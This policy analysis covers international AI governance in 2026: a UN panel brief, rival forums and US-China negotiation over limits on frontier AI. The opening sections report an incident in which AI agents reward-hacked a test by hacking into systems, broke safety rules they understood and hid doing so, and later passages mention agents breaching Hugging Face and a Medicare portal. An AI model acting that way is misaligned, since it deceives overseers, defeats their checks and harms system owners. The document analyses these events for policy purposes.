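Researchers had long warned that loss of control could occur when three conditions combine: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, quotes Bengio as saying that all three met last summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". AI agents went after a test result by illegitimate means, were skilled enough at hacking to get it, and faced only weak barriers.

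The Panel draws two lessons. The first is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a lapse that developers know how to fix. The second, more serious lesson is that the way developers train agents today can produce an agent that has aims nobody gave it, breaks safety rules it has understood, and hides having done so. Part of the explanation is reward hacking, in which an agent learns to raise its score without doing the task as intended. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. Stronger barriers may not hold once agents can understand and plan around them. The Panel also argues that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because failures cross borders and no single country or company sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

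The brief gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. It presents options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and makes no recommendations.

The Panel and the *International AI Safety Report* define loss of control differently. For the Panel, it means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only when nobody has a clear path to regaining control. Two governments could each cite one of these texts correctly and still misunderstand each other.

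Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the Panel's reading of the incident and argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They hold the company at fault because an agent with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will take a harmful shortcut. They also accuse the Panel of neglecting corporate liability, which they say already gives governments grounds to act without relying on a contested theory about catastrophe. Finally, they object to the Panel describing AI agents in human terms. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward.

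Tucker and colleagues' complaint about language is fair, and so is their point about liability, since a company can be held responsible for a badly secured test whatever caused its agents' behaviour. But they go too far in denying that this was misalignment, because their own account of the shortcut is close to what researchers mean by reward hacking. Whether training contributed also matters for policy. A better test environment would be enough if weak security were the whole problem, but if agents learn in training to get round rules, other companies' agents may do the same behind better barriers.

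### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to the UK government, an interim version was followed by a full edition in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France. The latest full edition came out in February 2026. Between editions, the team publishes short "key updates", the second of which came out in November 2025.

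A group of independent researchers led by Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD sit on an advisory panel, which the report describes as providing "technical feedback only". They do not approve the text or endorse any policy, so a government's seat on the panel does not show that it accepts any particular finding.

The report's narrower scope lets it cover frontier risks in more depth. Asked in February 2026 what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach five months later involved agents of this kind.

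The two assessments are not independent. Both involve Bengio, and the UN Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. If both texts make the same claim, an official should look up the underlying study before counting it as confirmed twice.

### Approval, speed and scope

The founders of a scientific body must decide how much say governments get over its text. Line-by-line approval, as at the IPCC, gives findings political weight but slows the work. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, while one by the equivalent body for biodiversity, where governments also approve the summaries, takes about three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says approval at the IPCC has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and had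 represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that this bloc wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more influence over nominations, while countries of the global North opposed any channel for political influence.

The North largely got its way. Neither the UN nor its member states approve the Panel's findings, though the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. Forgoing approval is the better choice for frontier AI, since a text that took even three years to approve would describe systems that nobody uses any more. But no government has committed itself to the findings, so states that want to base a treaty on them would still have to agree on the relevant facts in the negotiations.

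Even a yearly report can be slow. The FrontierMath record in the July report was out of date by September. Briefs can be faster, and the one on Hugging Face came out two months after OpenAI admitted its role. They get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" that it intends to update. This is acceptable when governments need quick advice about an incident, provided they check for a newer version before relying on the brief. Questions such as the effect of AI on jobs can wait for the annual report.

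The Panel's work is broad partly out of political necessity. At the February vote, China's delegate asked it to make capacity-building a core issue, and Iran's called for developing countries to be heard. A country without a frontier developer may care more about whether AI works in its hospitals and languages than about how AI agents behave in a Californian test environment. A panel that studied only frontier risks would probably have won fewer votes. The Panel can still go deeper in its briefs, though the next topics it names include child safety, the environment and governance tools.

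### Independence and access to data

Critics doubt the Panel's independence from companies as well as from governments. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Such people know the systems better than most academics, and they have to disclose their interests, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, which the resolution had left open. The July report represents a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, so it gives readers little idea of where the members differed.

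Governments also wanted to limit the UN bureaucracy's role, and according to Oweke they did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other UN agencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

The lack of access to laboratories is harder to remedy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself points out that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date.

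OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. This access was unusually good, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and under public pressure. The UN Panel relied on the researchers' results and on what the two companies had disclosed.

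A body that summarises research does not need to enter laboratories as long as somebody independent can. The Panel suggests deeper access for trusted evaluators and a permanent forum where developers, states and scientists meet. Neither would help much if a company refused to cooperate. Only the states where developers are based can easily compel them, and for frontier AI those are mostly the United States and China.

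The Panel's terms could change soon. Its next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate at a review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027. Governments that want published procedures, or a budget that does not depend on donors, can propose them at that review.

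## Choosing a forum for common rules and testing

Governments that accept the same evidence still have to agree on rules, and on tests that show whether an AI system meets them. They can do this in any of six forums. By December 2026, none had imposed a binding duty on a developer of frontier AI.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states | None | Second session on 3–4 May 2027 in New York |
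| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None | Next summit on 21–22 June 2027 in Geneva |
| G7 and OECD reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | None | In use, revised in May 2026 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Binding once in force | Needs four more ratifications |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Nine states and the EU | None | Publishing shared test methods |
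| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Agreement between governments | Signed in July 2026 |

### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel in the same resolution. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 60 ministers came, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a news item from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

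The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its main product so far is a summary that the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence": AI holds promise if countries weigh it against the risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. These points do not require anyone in particular to act, so no government could break them. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the co-chairs also admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

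The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and they showed part of the difficulty. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The second session has a harder task because governments have to agree on the wording themselves, whereas in Geneva the co-chairs could write up what they had heard. The session's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold talks to reach "common understandings" about priority areas in time for the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. A state that wants the UN to take up incident notification, for example, should propose it in these talks. It may not get another chance soon, since the Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more.

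### The AI summits

Britain started the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. The series has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the theme and the guests. This makes it easy to bring heads of government and company executives together, but nobody has the job of checking whether the previous summit's promises were kept.

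The most specific promise came from 16 AI developers, which agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish, before the next summit, frameworks for managing severe risks. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even the non-binding final statement.

India got both the United States and China to endorse the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) contains no binding commitments, which helps to explain the high number. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Participants "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources and "recognize" a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks, but they do not undertake to use either and set no deadlines. A government can cite the declaration to show that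 Washington and Beijing both accept the aim of secure AI, but cannot use it to hold them to any particular measure.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces the next summit, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who headed CERN until 2025, is helping to shape it as the Swiss government's delegate. Governments, companies and researchers can take part in preparatory events. These are the best place to make a specific proposal, because little can change once leaders arrive. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

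### Company reports to the OECD

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies can report how they follow the code by answering a common questionnaire, which covers topics such as how they identify risks and secure their models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes the answers. Readers can use them to compare companies, but nobody audits the answers, and a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

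The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. According to Brookings, the new version draws on additional sources of data and is accompanied by efforts to make more use of the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. At the G7 summit in Évian a month later, the leaders discussed incident sharing and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but their texts did not mention the process, which suggests limited political interest. Still, companies know the questionnaire, so a government could make a completed report a condition for public contracts without anyone else's consent.

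### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It calls its AI convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can also join (Council of Europe, 2024).

The Council of Europe (2026) reports that Albania became the 21st signatory of its AI convention in June 2026. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but not China or any African state. In late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state,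 so three member states and one other signatory still have to ratify. Even if all four did so in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The parties would then have several duties:

- They must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include testing before first use "where appropriate".
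- They must offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated.
- They must designate an independent body with enough powers and resources to oversee compliance.
- They must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that.

The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The research exemption matters for frontier AI because it could cover internal agents like the one in the Medicare breach.

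Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will implement them through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Two parties could therefore comply fully and impose very different requirements on the same developer.

The national reports would show whether parties comply, and the first would be due in 2029 at the earliest. Other parties could question the reports and make recommendations. No court hears complaints between states, and there is no penalty for a breach. Any party can leave with about three months' notice.

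The convention is therefore a poor tool for controlling frontier training, and it deals with human rights rather than catastrophic risk. But it is a framework, so the parties can add further agreements, and Article 25 already obliges them to exchange information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in the private sector. A protocol on notifying other states of AI incidents would fit within that framework.

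### The network of institutes and its joint tests

Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The member countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

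The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since it had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. The network lost little in practice, because it had never had the power to declare a model safe or unsafe and its joint work had been about test methods from the start. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published a best-practice document on the automated evaluation of language models.

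Its third joint exercise, published in July 2025, shows why this work has to come before common rules. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands of tests on AI agents and lists participants from every member except the United States.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acting as agents attempted about 1,500 tasks with some 1,200 simulated tools. The tests covered nine languages, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human annotators then checked their judgments. Kenya and France contributed new tasks, and several members translated the material into their own languages.

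The agents passed about 40% of the tests in English, slightly more than in other languages overall. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, pass rates had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the dataset was small, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

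The judges' results matter more for regulation. One judge disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so a regulator that relied on them would have let through agents that people considered unsafe.

The second strand, led by Britain, dealt with hacking. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on the same two sets of cybersecurity tasks, and then varied the settings. When they made the output more random, one model became less accurate while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no extra successes, though the testers warn that this may not hold for more capable models. They also found faults in the test computers in 13–40% of the tasks that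 the models failed, and such faults can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

If two states agree that no company may release a model that passes a certain hacking test, they could still reach different verdicts on the same model unless they also agree on the settings, the number of attempts and the judge. The network is the best place to settle such details. But the exercise kept the models anonymous and was meant to improve methods rather than rate products, so a government cannot use its results to decide whether to allow a particular system.

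### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

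Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Participants in a Brookings discussion a week after the signing saw an "optics exercise" without clear commitments, and remarked that few African states had joined. The remark about African states is wrong, since 10 of the 29 countries are African, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The criticism about commitments is fair so far, since the ministry's announcement contains broad aims such as "healthy, orderly development" but no duties for members, no budget and no date for starting work.

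A government invited to join WAICO should ask to see the voting rules, the contributions and the terms of any access to models, chips or training that China offers in return. Joining need not mean choosing between China and the United States. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

### What the main players want

The **United States** favours voluntary arrangements that help its companies sell AI abroad. It sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, and it got 34 other countries to back a statement on AI opportunity. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The US government is very unlikely to accept an international testing duty that goes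 further than what it asks of companies at home. It does take part in technical work on testing and talks directly to China.

**China** presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI, unlike an exclusive Western club. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that its freely available models had done more for this than its diplomacy. They also noted that Chinese AI law contains the same risk categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. The two powers may therefore be able to agree on technical definitions even while they build rival institutions. The participants disagreed on whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously yet.

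The **EU** is the strongest supporter of binding rules and warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. In May 2026 it ratified the Council of Europe convention, but later that year it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Because the EU applies the convention to companies through that Act, the delay also weakens the practical effect of ratification.

**Developing countries** mostly want computing power, skills and a say. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the first co-chairs of the Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that their worst fear is never catching up because AI develops so fast. These countries do not form a single camp. India hosts summits, Kenya belongs to the network of institutes and Brazil has joined WAICO. Joint testing can give them something in return for accepting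 safety rules. For example, the Kenyan experts who translated and annotated test material in Kiswahili also gained experience in evaluating AI.

### Wide or narrow membership

Wide membership weakens commitments because each additional government can object to the text, and the easiest way to keep them all is to remove whatever any of them dislikes. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains no obligations. Narrow membership avoids this problem but leaves out important states. The network of institutes does not include China, and Kenya is its only African member. WAICO does not include the United States.

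However, a small group does not necessarily agree on more than a large one. WAICO has few founders, and they have announced no duties. The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories and still leaves out defence. The network gets work done mainly because its task is narrow, and experts can agree on how to run a hacking test without settling who should lead the world in AI.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only networked and distributed cooperation can keep up with AI development. This is convincing for testing, where methods need revision every few months, but less so for duties that cost a state or company money, because a loose network cannot make anyone accept them. Such duties need a binding agreement that other states can join later. The Council of Europe convention makes joining later rather hard, because a non-European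 state that did not help draft it can join only after the convention has entered into force, by invitation and with the agreement of every existing party.

### Signs of a working forum

The verbs in a text are the quickest clue to whether it commits states to anything. States that "take note", "recognise" or "encourage" have promised nothing, while "each party shall report" creates a duty that a named actor can fail to perform. Phrases such as "as appropriate" can greatly weaken that duty, as in the convention's rule on testing before first use. If an official cannot tell from the text who has to do what and by when, the forum has not produced a commitment.

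Someone also has to check whether deadlines are met. The Seoul promise worked reasonably well in this respect because journalists and researchers could look for the companies' documents on the day they were due. A forum should keep a public list of what is due and what has arrived.

Published reports are more useful if they can embarrass someone, as ICAO's audits can. The OECD, by contrast, publishes what companies choose to write about themselves, and the network does not name the models it tests. Officials should check who writes a report, whether the author had access to the systems, and whether the subject could veto it.

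Consequences are the rarest sign, and none of the six AI forums can threaten anything like aviation's flight bans. Governments can impose consequences themselves by restricting market access, public contracts or chip exports. For example, a regulator could require any developer that sells to public agencies to pass tests that follow the network's published methods, with the settings fixed in advance. If several regulators adopted the same requirement, developers would face a common rule well before any treaty was in force.

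## Negotiating limits between the United States and China

A limit on frontier AI development would achieve very little without both the United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A deal between the two countries would therefore leave some time to bring in other states.

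### Why both sides race

The table below gives each outcome an invented value for each country, with the American value first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint alone does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

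Now suppose both governments come to believe the race may end in disaster for everyone, for instance because the winner loses control of its own system. Winning alone is then worth less, say 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side no longer gains by cheating on a partner that restrains, because it would get 2 instead of 3. But if its rival races, racing is still better, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If the United States thinks China will restrain with probability p, it can expect 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only if p is above one half.

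Fear of disaster can therefore prevent a race only if both sides share that fear and trust each other. If China still values a lone victory at 4, it will race whatever the United States does, and the United States will race too once it realises this. This is a practical reason to want scientific assessments that both governments accept.

Checks can make restraint worthwhile even if neither side fears disaster. In the first table, suppose each country has a probability q of discovering that the other is secretly racing early enough to resume racing too, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. A country that cheats then expects 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint if q exceeds one third. However, a government that expects lasting dominance from winning might value victory at 20 instead of 4, and checks would then have to catch about nine in ten cases of cheating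 to deter it.

The example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but companies do most of the racing. A government can therefore promise restraint only if it has the legal power to restrain its own developers.

### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply that the talks are about machines smarter than humans. The Chinese State Council published almost the same text but used the term "AI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater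 Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both versions.

The matching texts are useful because neither government can later deny having agreed to the channel, but they don't limit what either government can do. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's servers, officials in Washington would have to decide on their own whether to use the channel.

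The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and this time the accounts differ:

- **China's official summary** had one line on AI. It called on the two countries to communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- **Trump** told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details.
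- **Scott Bessent**, the US Treasury Secretary, went further. He told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks records the military agreement. Its scope is also unclear, since Thorbecke quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Other governments should therefore treat it as an American account of a conversation. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published written confirmation that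 Xi and President Joe Biden wanted humans to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, although that commitment was narrow and had no means of verification.

### Treaties that would limit development

Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter limits than the diplomats have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a full treaty to halt progress towards it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless tests show an unacceptable risk. *Toward a global regime for compute governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a global "pause button"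 that would cut off the computing power for dangerous training runs.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All parties; states outside lose access to AI chips | Once the treaty is in force, possibly for decades |
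| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Models above a compute threshold that safety institutes find too dangerous | All parties, which must include the United States and China | Audits from the start; a pause only after a finding of unacceptable risk |
| Compute pause button | Access to compute for dangerous training runs | Chip makers, data centres and their customers, through national law | Once chip tracking, licences and hardware controls exist |

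The MIRI draft is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known training run used about 500 times the upper limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the limit. Companies could keep running existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

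The ban on research is the most controversial part, and Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They defend this one with an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so a limit on compute alone would soon lose its effect. They think inspectors could check the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

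An Executive Council would run the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. Each could veto any decision of the technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This control over the technical body gives both countries a reason to join. But the Council must also approve inspections of suspicious sites, and because it acts by consensus, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory as the treaty is drafted. To compensate, the draft supports each country's independent intelligence gathering.

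The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist and that the treaty would give up the American lead. They also argue that governments must act before developers have trained a dangerous system, since a limit on training does not restrict a model that already exists. That argument was easier to make in 2025 than it is now, because developers now generate most of their new code with AI. A halt to training would leave them with capable tools for further research, so the treaty would have to rely on its research ban more than the drafters expected.

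**The conditional treaty** requires less of governments at the outset. Developers above the threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management. The audits would continue during development, and government institutes would examine the models' internal workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign, because it would expect never to have to enforce a pause.

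It is hard to tell when the condition has been met. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test of dangerous abilities suggests a model is harmless, but passing does not prove it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions perfectly and still be unable to help an amateur build a biological weapon. Righetti therefore proposes working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help.

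States would probably let only their own institutes examine the inside of their most sensitive models, so the United States and China would each have to take the word of the other's institute that a model was safe. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that shared its functions. To keep each side from passing its own models, the treaty should at least name the tests in advance and reverse the burden of proof, so that a disputed result leads to a pause.

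**The pause button** would give governments the means to stop AI training without committing them to use it. The proposal involves putting tamper-proof limits on chips, licensing their use and tracking them through the supply chain. Governments could start tracking chips without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but the hardware controls need more research and may require changes to millions of chips already in use. If one country controlled a system that can stop any large training run, it could use that system against its rivals, so China would be unlikely to accept one controlled by the United States. Both countries would have to hold a key and agree beforehand whether one key is enough to stop a run or to restart one.

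Negotiators of any of these agreements would also have to set a threshold for training compute. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a global moratorium, set it at 10²¹ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI has suggested 10²⁵. Both are well below the largest known run, so a ban at either level would end the training of new frontier models by present methods. A ban just above today's largest run would only stop runs from growing. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers propose a review every couple of months. Frequent reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but they also give each side more chances to reopen negotiations.

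### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain each other without a treaty. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and this threat should discourage countries from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rivals would begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

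In the payoff example, the threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing alone, because a rival would wreck the project before it produced any benefit. The threat can deter even a government that does not fear losing control of AI. It also requires no signed agreement, and both countries already have hackers who could carry it out.

Deterrence through threats of sabotage may not be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country approaching a decisive lead in AI may look much like one building an ordinary commercial product, so its rivals might strike too early or notice too late. Sabotage may also only delay a developer, which can keep copies of the model weights and resume elsewhere. Both sides would want to hide and disperse their data centres, which would make later inspections harder. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could also start a war between two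 nuclear powers.

Defenders reply that even an uncertain threat can deter a state if it makes a bid for dominance a bad gamble. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from harmless ones. These measures would reduce the risk of misjudgement, but they require the two governments to agree on which projects are unacceptable and how to recognise them. Negotiating a limit consists mostly of reaching that same agreement.

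Scher and colleagues do not rule out force either. Under their draft treaty, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that builds superintelligence, and could then disrupt its work by other means. The draft first defines the forbidden activity and provides a process for resolving disputes. Sabotage is less dangerous as a last resort for enforcing a published limit than as a substitute for one, because the target then knows what will provoke an attack and how to avoid it.

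### Who would gain from a limit

Many American opponents of limits argue that a pause would give China the lead, and they expect China to be less careful about safety and to use AI for repression and military power. This is a good argument against a unilateral American pause. Its strength against a mutual limit depends on whether China could cheat undetected, because an unverified promise would favour the side more willing to break it.

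Leading Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government have recently taken steps on safety, which weakens the claim that China does not care about it. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke describes the companies' recent steps as a break with that record. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to its AI safety framework, and it plans a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

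These are mostly voluntary steps by companies, and they do not show that the Chinese state would keep to a treaty. But Thorbecke also points out that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear machines that nobody controls. Carelessness is also not unique to China. An American developer's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, and Chinese officials can cite both cases when they ask which side is less scrupulous.

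A system for tracking chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government monitor and repress its own people. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse, since even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is near. For others, a treaty that limits monitoring to large data centres is easier to defend than one that also restricts research.

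China has the opposite fear. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that it will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Whether a limit does so depends on what it measures:

- **A common ceiling on training runs** favours China. Its developers could work their way up to the ceiling while American ones waited, and the American advantage in chips would matter less.
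- **A common limit on growth**, for example in each country's stock of chips, favours the United States, because it preserves the existing gap.

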